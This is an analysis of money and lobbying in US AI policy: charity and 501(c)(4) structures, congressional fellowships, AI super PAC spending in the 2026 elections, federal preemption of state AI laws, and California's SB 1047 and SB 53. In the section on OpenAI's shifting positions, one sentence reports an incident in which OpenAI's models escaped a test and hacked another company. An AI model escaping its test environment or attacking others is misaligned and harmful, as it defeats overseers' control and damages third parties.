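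A charity can lobby through an affiliated 501(c)(4), as the Supreme Court noted in 1983 when it upheld the limits on charities' own lobbying in *Regan v. Taxation with Representation*. The two must be separate legal bodies with separate accounts. They can share an office and employees, but the 501(c)(4) has to pay its share of the rent and salaries, so staff keep records of how they divide their time. If the charity gives the 501(c)(4) money without restricting it to charitable work, the grant counts as lobbying by the charity. The 501(c)(4) therefore needs its own donors, and in practice the two groups can lobby only as much as those donors will fund without a tax deduction.

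### Paying for staff in government

Funders can also pay for people who work inside government. The best-known example in AI policy is the fellowship run by the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains technology specialists and places them in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks.

Two sets of rules allow outside organisations to pay people who work in the federal government. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities and certain nonprofits, which may keep paying them. Congress has its own rules for fellows with outside salaries. In the House, the fellowship must mainly educate the fellow, and the office may not assign work that benefits the sponsor in any way beyond that education. Tax law treats a fellow's salary as paying for training and public service, whereas lobbying means presenting a view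 on specific legislation to the people who make it. The IRS also counts a private foundation's grants to individuals for study or travel as taxable expenditures unless the foundation meets extra conditions, which gives foundations a further reason to use an organisation like Horizon.

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was funding through Horizon the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group. The critics Politico interviewed feared that the fellows would shift lawmakers' attention from harms such as bias to speculative catastrophes. They also worried that proposals to license advanced models might favour leading developers with ties to the same funder. Open Philanthropy said that Horizon ran its programme independently, and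 Horizon denied pushing a policy agenda.

The critics were right that the programme gives its funder influence that does not appear in lobbying reports. Congressional offices have few technical staff, and a fellow who can explain how developers train a model may soon help draft the questions for a hearing. But the host office chooses the fellow and supervises the work, so the funder has much less control than a client has over a lobbyist. Politico established who paid for the fellows, which is weaker evidence than a bill that a fellow had altered to suit the funder would be.

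Horizon still runs the fellowship on the same basic model. It trains fellows in how government works, helps them find a host and supports them during the placement. The fellowship covers AI, biotechnology and other emerging technologies.

### Super PACs

A super PAC can raise unlimited money from individuals, companies and unions and spend it on advertisements that tell people how to vote. To count as independent, it may not give money to candidates or coordinate its advertising with them. Donors get no tax deduction, and the Federal Election Commission (FEC) publishes their names.

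Super PACs must report their independent expenditures within 48 hours, or within 24 as the vote approaches. Digital Freedom Fund's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), from a cryptocurrency super PAC, is typical. In late September the fund bought $2.97 million of direct mail in Ohio's Senate race, half of it for the Republican Jon Husted and half against the Democrat Sherrod Brown. The form lists the firm it paid, the purpose, the dates and the candidates. The signer certifies, under penalty of perjury, that the committee did not act in cooperation with a candidate or at a candidate's suggestion. Super PACs disclose their donors' names later, in monthly or quarterly reports.

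These disclosures have gaps. When a 501(c)(4) gives to a super PAC, the super PAC's report names the organisation but usually not its donors. Payments to a newly formed company can also hide who did the work. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept, over $30 million of Leading the Future's money passed through recently formed companies in Delaware. One watchdog group argues that this broke the FEC's disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not answer The Intercept's request for comment.

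Federal contractors may not give to super PACs, which is a reason for a technology company to leave such gifts to its executives. Foreign nationals may not pay for American election campaigns unless they are permanent residents. A foreign citizen such as Jaan Tallinn can fund a charity that lobbies, but he could give to a super PAC only if he held permanent residence.

### The money in the 2026 elections

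Leading the Future began in August 2025, following a model that had worked for the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024 the crypto super PAC Fairshake spent heavily against Sherrod Brown, who lost his Senate seat, and took credit for his defeat. *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) reports that the new group started with $100 million and aimed to defeat candidates who favoured stricter rules. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million, and Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, together gave $25 million.

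Brockman then withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because OpenAI's staff revolted, according to *AI safety money floods into political races*, an Axios report of 14 October (Curi, 2026). Leading the Future's FEC filing showed no new donations in the third quarter, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

Its main rival is Public First, the network around the nonprofit Public First Action. Gage puts Anthropic's gifts to the nonprofit at $40 million. Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, The Intercept's analysis of election spending, that Anthropic barred the use of its money on elections. The nonprofit can meet this condition and still fund campaigns by spending Anthropic's money on lobbying and advertisements about AI policy and saving other donors' money for campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive,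 Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own money to the network.

Guardrails Alliance, a newer group, tries to make AI industry money a liability for the candidates who benefit from it. Gage lists AI company employees and two unions, for teachers and professors, among its sources of money. The group had raised $11.7 million by mid-October, divided between a super PAC and a 501(c)(4), which need not publish its donors. *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reports that it targeted candidates of both parties in competitive districts. Some Democrats objected that attacks on their own members could help elect Republicans less willing to regulate.

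By the same date, AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the elections, according to the analysis that Curi reported. The figure includes donations from researchers at OpenAI and at Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, so it covers more than super PAC advertising. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and belongs to New York's effective altruism community, told Axios that he gave in response to early fundraising by Leading the Future, which opposes regulation. He feared that politicians would keep quiet about AI if a rich and ruthless group might go after them.

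More than two-fifths of what the two main networks spent in the primaries went toward supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, a New York assemblyman who had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI law, was seeking the Democratic nomination in New York's 12th congressional district. According to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge counted $21.3 million from the two together, out of $50.7 million they spent in all the primaries. Bores finished second in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

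After that, the industry's network became cautious. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in seats its candidates were sure to win. By Sledge's count, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. The table below lists some of the best-documented contests. The amounts come mainly from Stan's report and *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), a race-by-race account by a writer who tracks technology money in politics.

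| Race | AI-related spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: $8.1 million against Alex Bores; Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost to Micah Lasher |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: up to $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost to Annie Andrews (D) |
| Montana 1st | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Flint lost |
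| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary; Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout lost to Don Davis (D) |
| Colorado 8th | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost to Manny Rutinel (D) |
| Alabama 2nd | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary | Marques lost to Shomari Figures (D) |
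| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in his primary | Ricketts won |
| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, a pro-AI group: $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Collins lost to Troy Jackson (D) |

The South Carolina figure depends heavily on the method of counting. Press reports put it at $4.8 million, White put it at nearly $4.1 million, including Graham's primary runoff, and Gage found $3.2 million in FEC records. Two groups' figures can be safely compared only if they come from the same source.

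Public First also supported Scott Wiener, who won a seat in Congress after carrying SB 1047 and SB 53 in California's Senate. In Florida's 25th district, Leading the Future backed the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, who beat the Republican Public First supported.

White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, counted $79 million from AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats by election day, $50.2 million of it to help Democrats and $28.8 million to help Republicans. Much of the Democratic sum was spent on the fight over Bores, where money on both sides counted as helping a Democrat. Another tracker, run by the publication Transformer, had $72.3 million by 6 November, according to Gage, and attributed $27.9 million to groups that favour light regulation and $44.4 million to those that want more of it. The totals differ, presumably because the two trackers include different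 committees. The committees' post-election reports were due on 3 December, so small revisions are likely.

Money for regulation thus exceeded money against it by about three to two, though Leading the Future had started with more. Much of the industry's money was never spent on a race. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to super PACs and to groups that hide their donors. This total includes money from Anthropic, so not all of it was given to oppose regulation. Not all of it was for campaign advertising either, since nonprofits can spend it on lobbying, and Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the vote.

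### Whether the money changed the results

Groups on every side published flattering win rates, which are poor evidence because a super PAC can give small sums to dozens of candidates who are going to win anyway. Fairshake advertised success in 86 of 93 races, but *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separates the close contests from the rest. Fairshake won all 74 races where its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, and 10 of 18 where the outcome was in doubt. Leading the Future's wins also came mostly in safe seats. Gage counts three competitive general election races for it, in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina, and it lost all three. Its record would be better if Moskowitz's district counted as competitive.

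The opposite claim, that money for regulation won the election, also calls for caution. All 11 targets of Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, a similar group, were defeated. But both groups targeted Husted in Ohio, so they opposed ten candidates in all, and nine of those were Republicans in a very bad year for Republicans. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reported that they also took at least seven Senate seats, including one in Kansas, where they had last won in 1932.

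Figures for all outside spending show how strong that tide was. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026), a tally from FEC filings, found that 44% of outside money in the general election backed winners. The share was 3% for SLF PAC, the main Republican group in Senate races, and 100% for WinSenate, its Democratic counterpart. WinSenate may well have run better advertisements, but no difference in skill would explain that gap, so a group's success in 2026 mostly shows which party it supported.

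Public First is a useful comparison because it backed candidates from both parties with the same message and many of the same donors. Its Democrats won, including Rutinel in Colorado, Wiener in California and Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania. Most of its Republicans lost. If its money had been decisive, the two groups should have done about equally well. The network chose its candidates and spent different amounts on each, so the comparison is imperfect, but the difference in results is hard to explain without the national swing.

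Primaries are a better test because all the candidates belong to one party. In the primary with by far the most AI money, the side backing Bores spent nearly twice as much as its opponents and lost. That counts against the idea that AI money can simply buy a nomination. The $15 million may still have helped Bores, who might have finished further behind without it. His defeat also wasn't a clear victory for Leading the Future, because the winner had campaigned on AI safety too. Bot Mutiny reported that Bores thought the spending had made AI a more prominent issue.

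Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles, is the only Guardrails Alliance target whose defeat can't be explained by the swing against Republicans. His loss is the group's best evidence that its advertising worked, but incumbents lose for many local reasons, and a single race can't distinguish their effect from that of the advertising.

Voters may also have cared about AI without prompting from super PACs. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. People tend to overstate a subject's importance when an exit poll asks about it, but voters also sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. In South Carolina, Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline", which may have made the industry's $4.8 million do Graham more harm than good.

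A large PAC can influence lawmakers who believe it might spend against them, even if it doesn't win many races. Eliosoff feared this influence, which election results can't measure because a legislator's decision to drop a bill to avoid a fight doesn't appear in FEC records. The threat is weaker after 2026. Stan reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But Leading the Future calls its campaign a "multi-cycle effort" and has kept more than $20 million for the next cycle, about twice what it spent on this year's general election.

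## Federal or state rules: what the groups want and why

Leading the Future wants one federal law to override state AI laws, while most of the groups it fought in 2026 want to keep the state laws. Nearly everyone in the dispute asks for a "national standard", but that could mean a law that overrides every state statute or one that leaves them all in force, so a reader has to check what each proposal would do to state law.

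### Five ways to treat state law

A moratorium temporarily stops states from making or enforcing AI laws, whether or not Congress replaces them. The 2025 House plan was a moratorium. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), it covered state rules that "limit," "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, but not laws that facilitated AI.

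A federal ceiling replaces state law with a standard that states may not exceed, while a federal floor sets a minimum and lets states be stricter. Congress can also limit an override to certain subjects. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft of March 2026 would restrict state rules on AI development but keep some state powers over consumer protection, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Another option is for Congress to leave state laws formally in force but withhold federal money from states that enforce them. *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, notes that lawmakers also tried this before the end of 2025.

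California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework. The table shows what each approach would do to that duty.

| Federal approach | Effect on California's duty to publish a safety framework |
|---|---|
| Moratorium | California cannot enforce the duty during the ban. Unless Congress adds a duty of its own, publishing becomes voluntary. |
| Ceiling | A federal duty takes its place, and California may not ask for more. |
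| Floor | Developers must meet the federal duty and anything stricter that California requires. |
| Override limited to some subjects | The duty falls if safety frameworks are on the list. Laws on other subjects survive. |
| Condition on federal funds | The duty stays in force, but California loses money if it enforces it. |

Real bills combine these approaches. The Obernolte–Trahan draft of June 2026, called the Great American AI Act, would have set a three-year ceiling on rules for one subject, the development of AI models. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which followed in July, has no time limit but covers a narrower list of subjects: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI, apply general laws and set rules for their own purchases.

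The FRONTIER Act would probably replace California's duty to publish a safety framework with a federal one. The federal duty would be stronger in one respect, because the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks, whereas California has no practical way to reject a thin one. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something*, an analysis from the legal think tank Institute for Law & AI, that Elon Musk's xAI complies with California's SB 53 by publishing a bare-bones document. But developers would have a year after enactment to publish a framework under the federal law. If the Act overrode California's law immediately, there could be months when neither government could require one.

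The ban on state rules also applies more broadly than the federal duty. The duty covers only developers that, over three years, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development, while the ban protects anyone who builds or owns an AI model. A state could not require a smaller company to disclose its catastrophic risks, even though the federal government would not require it either. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so it could not extend the duty to smaller companies if dangerous models became cheaper to train.

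The bill forbids states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" but does not define "new". A court could conceivably read "new" as exempting laws already in force, although the ban on enforcement suggests that the bill covers them too.

Sponsors' and press descriptions of a bill can mislead on this point. A document from Trahan's office described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized" under the June draft, but Roll Call found that the text did not distinguish this from preemption. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) listed Illinois's law among those the draft would not override.

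The June draft applied to state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Bullock expects courts to judge a state law by what it does in practice, not by what it claims to regulate. He cites a Supreme Court case about California's ban on selling certain meat. The Court held that the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law did not let states do. If courts read the draft the same way, it would also have displaced California's rule that developers summarise their training data, a Texas law against building systems to produce child abuse material, and parts of Colorado's AI law. It might also have displaced state laws on chatbots and children, if companies could obey them only by changing how they train a model.

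### The case for one national rule

Obernolte and Trahan write in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that the risks of AI "don't stop at state lines". A developer usually releases the same model everywhere, so California's legislature can shape a product for people who can't vote there. This is a good reason for Congress to legislate, but a federal floor would cover the whole country too. People elsewhere also benefit when California makes a company publish its safety framework, because anyone can read it. The argument supports a ceiling only if additional state rules do more harm than good.

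Supporters of a federal ceiling object to the cost of complying with many different state laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for "a minimally burdensome national standard", not "fifty discordant ones", in a framework that eWeek's *Trump Releases Federal AI Blueprint to Shape US Tech Policy* quotes. According to WilmerHale's *White House Releases National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the administration believes that the growth of state AI laws creates barriers to innovation. A year earlier, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025) counted more than 781 AI bills pending in state legislatures.

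Pending bills are a poor measure of compliance costs, because companies do not have to obey a bill that never passes. Only three states have enacted comparable frontier laws, and those laws are very similar. Bullock calls their transparency provisions substantially identical and says that California's law imposes very few obligations. One difference is the deadline for reporting a serious safety incident, which is normally 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. A company can meet both deadlines by using the shorter one everywhere. Comparing legal texts does not show what developers spend on compliance, but the existing frontier laws are probably not a heavy burden on companies that spend billions on AI.

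The cost argument is stronger for laws that states may pass later. If a dozen states followed Illinois in requiring outside audits, with different auditors, methods and deadlines, a developer might have to pay for much of the same work several times. The argument is also stronger for laws on hiring or chatbots, which vary more and apply to more companies.

Small firms, for which Engine lobbies, would find such differences hardest to manage because they have few lawyers. But the safety duties in frontier laws fall mainly on much larger companies. Laws about using AI are the most likely to bind a small business directly, and the FRONTIER Act leaves most of them to the states. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsored the act, praised it for sparing small innovators "unnecessary federal red tape", according to Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. He was right about federal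 duties, but the bill would do little about the state rules that small firms have most reason to dislike, so the difficulties these firms face are an argument for a much broader override of state law.

National security is the best reason for federal leadership. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI told the White House in March 2025 that China could benefit if American companies had to comply with "overly burdensome state laws". That claim depends on the burden being heavy, which the evidence on frontier laws does not support. Bullock makes a better argument, that only the federal government has the expertise, money and legal powers to manage a serious threat from advanced AI, and that it needs years to build an agency that can do the work. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company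 to withdraw it from public use. Bullock thinks officials were improvising with powers that Congress had never designed for AI.

He also doubts that a state can supervise audits well. Illinois lets AI companies choose and pay their own auditors and gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules, so auditors may compete for business by being lenient. Under the June draft, a federal agency would have licensed auditors and policed their conflicts of interest.

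None of this requires Congress to abolish state laws, since a federal agency could license auditors while SB 53 stayed in force. Bullock himself thought the June draft would do more harm than good as written, because it would block too many future state laws. He would accept what he calls "one-to-one" preemption, in which states lose power over a subject only where federal law imposes a robust duty on the same subject instead.

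### The case for state authority

Public Citizen mainly argues that states have protected people while Congress has not. In *Robo-Trump*, a report for the group, Claypool (2025) credits states with passing laws against AI-generated child abuse material, deepfakes and workplace surveillance. The argument holds up well because Congress still hasn't passed a comprehensive AI statute.

Supporters of an override can answer that Congress won't act without one. Obernolte supported the 2025 moratorium, which would have put almost nothing in place of state laws. By June 2026 he had accepted federal audits and incident reporting, and in return Trahan had accepted a broad override. If groups refuse every such compromise, there may be no federal law, and officials may go on improvising as they did with Fable 5. Democratic control of Congress should reduce the concessions needed, but a bill will still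 need some Republican votes in the Senate.

Claypool also attributes the push for federal override of state rules to money, and counts more than $1.1 billion in political and lobbying spending by the technology industry and its investors. That total is a poor measure of spending on this issue, because Elon Musk supplied 46% of the political portion and the list of spenders includes the AI safety donor Dustin Moskovitz.

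States can also test rules before Congress adopts them. According to Bullock, some of the June draft's transparency provisions come almost word for word from SB 53. Illinois was the first of the three states to require outside audits, and Virginia decided to study a system of licensed auditors before creating one. Colorado replaced its contested law on algorithmic bias with lighter requirements, which suggests a state can correct a mistake fairly quickly. A permanent federal ceiling would end such trials in the subjects it covered.

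States have experimented less with frontier AI rules than this suggests. Their three disclosure laws are nearly identical, so they provide little evidence about which rules work best, and Illinois's audits have not begun. States have shown that legislatures can pass such laws and that companies can operate under them, but not yet that the laws prevent accidents.

The groups most fear that Congress will replace good state laws with a weaker federal one. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told the Washington Examiner that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" and trades away child safety, civil rights and consumer laws "for nothing in return". She was wrong that the draft offered nothing, because it included audits that neither California nor New York requires. Her worry about child safety laws was more reasonable, because courts might have read the word "development"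 in the draft broadly.

The FRONTIER Act addresses much of that worry by leaving laws that protect minors to the states. It would also let the federal government suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $10 million a day. No state agency could use that power as effectively, so on catastrophic risk the act is not simply a weaker substitute for state law. But in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the group's president, Brad Carson, objects that the act would override state law at once, while a working market for audits would take years to set up. Carson also wants the override to expire and fears that courts could apply it to laws on patient and consumer safety.

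Congress could answer the objection about timing by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement is working. Supporters of a single national rule would find it harder to accept an expiry date for preemption, because companies would then face differing state laws again.

### Conservatives who defend the states

Some conservatives also defend state authority. Seventeen Republican governors opposed the 2025 moratorium and said that removing state power without proper debate was "the antithesis of what our Founders envisioned". The Heritage Foundation, a leading conservative think tank, said the moratorium would override legitimate state efforts to curb large technology companies "with no federal safeguards to replace them". The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium* includes both statements, along with one from 40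 state attorneys general.

These people objected to a ban that offered almost nothing in exchange, so they would not necessarily oppose the FRONTIER Act. Heritage's wording leaves room for a deal that includes real federal protections. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, sounded less open to a deal in June 2026, when he called federal preemption a "non-starter". The Institute for Family Studies, which promotes marriage and family life, later joined progressive groups in asking the Senate to preserve state power.

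### Who would accept a trade

In July 2025 more than 100 organisations, including the Tech Oversight Project, Public Citizen and Encode, wrote to President Trump that "there is no acceptable version of an AI moratorium". Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025) reproduces the letter. The signatories also said they were united against preemption in general, and that Americans deserved both federal protection and the right for their states to go further.

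Public Knowledge, a consumer group that works on technology, signed that letter and opposed the June 2026 draft, but it backed the FRONTIER Act in August after the sponsors narrowed the override. Its senior policy counsel, Nicholas Garcia, called the bill the best proposal so far, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*, from Lori Trahan's office. The office had an interest in publicising a critic's support, but the group did change its position. AVERI, an institute that promotes independent AI audits, also welcomed the narrower override in a statement on Capitol Releases.

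The table places groups and officials by what they have said about state law.

| Position | Who has taken it |
|---|---|
| Override, with light federal duties | The White House (March 2026); NetChoice, which backed the 2025 moratorium and attacked the June draft's audits |
| Override of limited subjects in exchange for strong federal duties | Obernolte and Trahan (since July 2026); Public Knowledge (since August 2026); AVERI, which still wants changes; Bullock, if the exchange is one-to-one |
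| Willing to negotiate, but not satisfied by the FRONTIER Act | Americans for Responsible Innovation (July 2026) |
| Federal floor with no override | The Tech Oversight Project, Public Citizen, Demand Progress and Encode |
| Similar state laws now and a mandatory national law later | OpenAI (2026) |

NetChoice wants federal law to displace state law, but it objected to the June draft because audits and data-sharing could expose companies' trade secrets. The presidents of the American Federation of Teachers and the Association of Flight Attendants gave the same draft a "hard no" because it would block state laws and, in their view, give billionaires free rein.

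Chamber of Progress's position is less clear, because the federal safety standards it requests could be either a minimum that states may exceed or a limit that they may not. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the audits in the June draft and the seriousness of its sponsors but still wanted states to lead. Saying that these groups support federal regulation is too vague to be useful.

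### The letter of 16 September 2026

By September the best chance of a federal law that year was in the Senate. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were negotiating a bill that would impose safety duties and override state laws. Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that the talks were already in difficulty over how far to go. Stan reported that the main dispute was who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test and verify their models.

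On 16 September, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to Thune and the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, with three demands that they called the "minimum threshold" for a federal framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They wanted binding safety standards set by the government rather than AI companies, mandatory independent audits, and a strong federal floor that left states free to add their own rules.

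The signatories included the Tech Oversight Project, Public Citizen, Common Sense Media and Consumer Reports, alongside the Future of Life Institute, Secure AI Project and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. All endorsed the statement that advanced AI poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". This was a notable step for the accountability groups, which focus on present harms. The text they signed mentions child safety rules for chatbots, one of their favourite causes, only among other measures that deserve attention.

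The coalition was also much smaller than in July 2025. Six organisations signed both letters, and Demand Progress took part each time through a different legal entity. The many civil rights groups and unions that signed the earlier letter did not sign the new one. This does not prove that they disagreed with it, since the new letter was about frontier AI, while the earlier one also covered hiring, housing and health care.

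The FRONTIER Act would satisfy only some of these demands. It would require outside audits and have the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. But developers would still choose their own risk thresholds and decide first whether to release a dangerous model, as Carson had complained in July. The Act would also prevent states from setting stricter rules on the subjects it covers.

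Public Knowledge signed the letter only weeks after backing that bill. It may regard the letter as an opening position and the FRONTIER Act as an acceptable result, or it may have wanted better terms from the Senate than the House sponsors had offered. Either way, a group's signature on the letter is weak evidence that it would reject any bill without a floor, and its position on a specific bill is a better guide.

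### Do the groups simply prefer the government where they can win?

OpenAI's record is the clearest case for suspicion. In March 2025 it asked Washington for relief from state laws. After federal override stalled, it began lobbying large states to pass similar laws that the industry could accept. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, called this "reverse federalism" in a May 2026 Politico interview that Encode carries on its website. He wanted big states to mirror one another and "de facto create a national standard". Two months later, Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, presented the laws of California, New York and Illinois as steps towards a common baseline.

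The news site Forkast reported that by September OpenAI was supporting further requirements in California while calling for mandatory national rules. It linked the endorsement to an incident in which OpenAI's models had escaped a test and hacked another company. Safety concerns may explain some of the change, but Politico had already described the state campaign in May as a backup strategy for a company whose federal plans were foundering. Stan (2026) argues in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* that OpenAI's apparently conflicting positions make sense if its constant aim is to help write the rules. That explanation fits the record better than a principled view of federalism does, though OpenAI has consistently wanted uniform rules.

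The groups on the other side have a similar interest. They have won their victories in state capitals, and for most of this period Republicans who wanted an override controlled Congress and the White House. A floor also gives supporters of strict rules two chances to win, because they can ask a state for whatever Congress refuses, while a ceiling lets opponents of regulation block strict rules by winning once. Groups that want strict rules therefore have reason to prefer a floor whichever party is in power, and those that want light rules have reason to prefer a ceiling.

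Public Knowledge dropped its opposition to a federal override of state laws when the override became narrower, while Republicans still controlled Congress. This suggests that the terms of an override can matter more to a group than which level of government sets the rules. The Republican governors are a mixed case, because they were defending their own powers but opposing their own party's leaders in Washington.

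The new Congress will make the motives on both sides easier to judge. Under Republican control, some groups demanded a federal minimum that states could exceed. If they accept a federal limit on state rules from Democrats, with no stronger duties than the FRONTIER Act's, their earlier defence of the states will look tactical. Suspicion about OpenAI's motives will weaken if it keeps supporting new state duties once a federal override looks likely to pass.

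## Getting a frontier AI law through a state legislature

In 2025 and 2026, Encode, Secure AI Project or both worked on frontier AI bills in at least five states. California and Illinois passed their bills, but Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee did not, even though no committee member in Utah or Nebraska voted against the bill. New York also passed a law, but its governor insisted on weakening it.

The steps are much the same in every state. A group picks a state and a legislator, drafts a bill, recruits allies, commissions a poll to show that voters support it, negotiates amendments and then has to satisfy the governor. Each step involves a choice that may cause problems later, as California's sponsor organisations found in 2024.

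### SB 1047: a demanding bill and a veto

Starting in California made sense because most of the leading developers have their headquarters there, but it also meant asking legislators to regulate some of the state's richest employers. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. Three organisations sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice (now Encode) and Economic Security California Action, part of the same network as the Economic Security Project.

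The sponsors had different reasons for supporting the bill. In a press release from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety spoke of reducing "the risk of critical harm", while Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action criticized Big Tech's "outsized influence and unchecked power". The bill addressed both concerns by combining safety duties with CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for researchers and startups.

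The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), describing the draft bill a year later, wrote that it applied to models trained with 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before training one, a developer had to have cybersecurity protections and the ability to shut the whole system down. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm, and it could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The developer also had to hire an outside auditor, and a new Board of Frontier Models would set auditing standards and update the law's scope by regulation.

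If a model caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent risk to public safety, its developer could face a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, and up to 30% for a repeat offence. For a model with a $100 million computing bill, those limits were $10 million and $30 million.

SB 1047's strictest provision was its ban on releasing models that were too risky. A company can comply with a disclosure rule by publishing an honest document, but under this ban a court could have decided after an accident that the company had misjudged the risk and should never have released the model.

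The California Senate Judiciary Committee recorded support from labour organisations and many technology companies, and opposition from the Chamber of Progress and a coalition of industry associations. KQED quoted the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who objected to startups having to hire lawyers and auditors "to guard against purely hypothetical risks". The bill covered companies that spent $100 million training a model, which few startups could do. But it also covered companies that spent $10 million modifying one, as Andrews reported in *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*, so better-funded startups had some reason to worry.

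The sponsors' allies included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers. According to an encyclopedia entry on the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, the Center for AI Safety found in a poll that 77% of Californians supported making companies test their models for safety risks. Most people will agree to safety tests in general, so the figure is weak evidence that they wanted this particular bill, but it did suggest that voting for it was unlikely to anger many voters. The sponsors had less success with developers. Anthropic, one of the friendlier ones, wrote that parts of the bill still seemed "concerning or ambiguous".

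The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 49 votes to 15 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it applied strict standards to a large model even when people used it for basic tasks. But he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he asked a group of experts to study what the state should do. The sponsors had persuaded both chambers, but a second attempt would have to be based on what Newsom was willing to sign.

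### SB 53: waiting for the governor's experts

Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53. Encode and Economic Security California Action were sponsors again, and Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The first version left out nearly everything contentious. The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) described it in April as protecting employees who reported critical risks and reviving CalCompute. The committee received no opposition in time for the hearing, and the Senate passed the bill 37 to 0 on 28 May.

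The governor's experts published their final report on 17 June. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley led them. The group endorsed no bill but favoured more transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation, an approach it called "trust but verify".

On 9 July, Wiener announced amendments based on the report. Large developers would have to publish a safety protocol, publish a risk report with each new model and tell the Attorney General about serious incidents within 15 days. Encode AI (2025) stressed in its press release that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made similar voluntary commitments.

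It would now be awkward for Newsom to veto his own experts' advice, or for the companies to oppose what they had promised to do. In return, the sponsors had largely limited themselves to what the experts recommended, and they did not revive the ban on releasing dangerous models.

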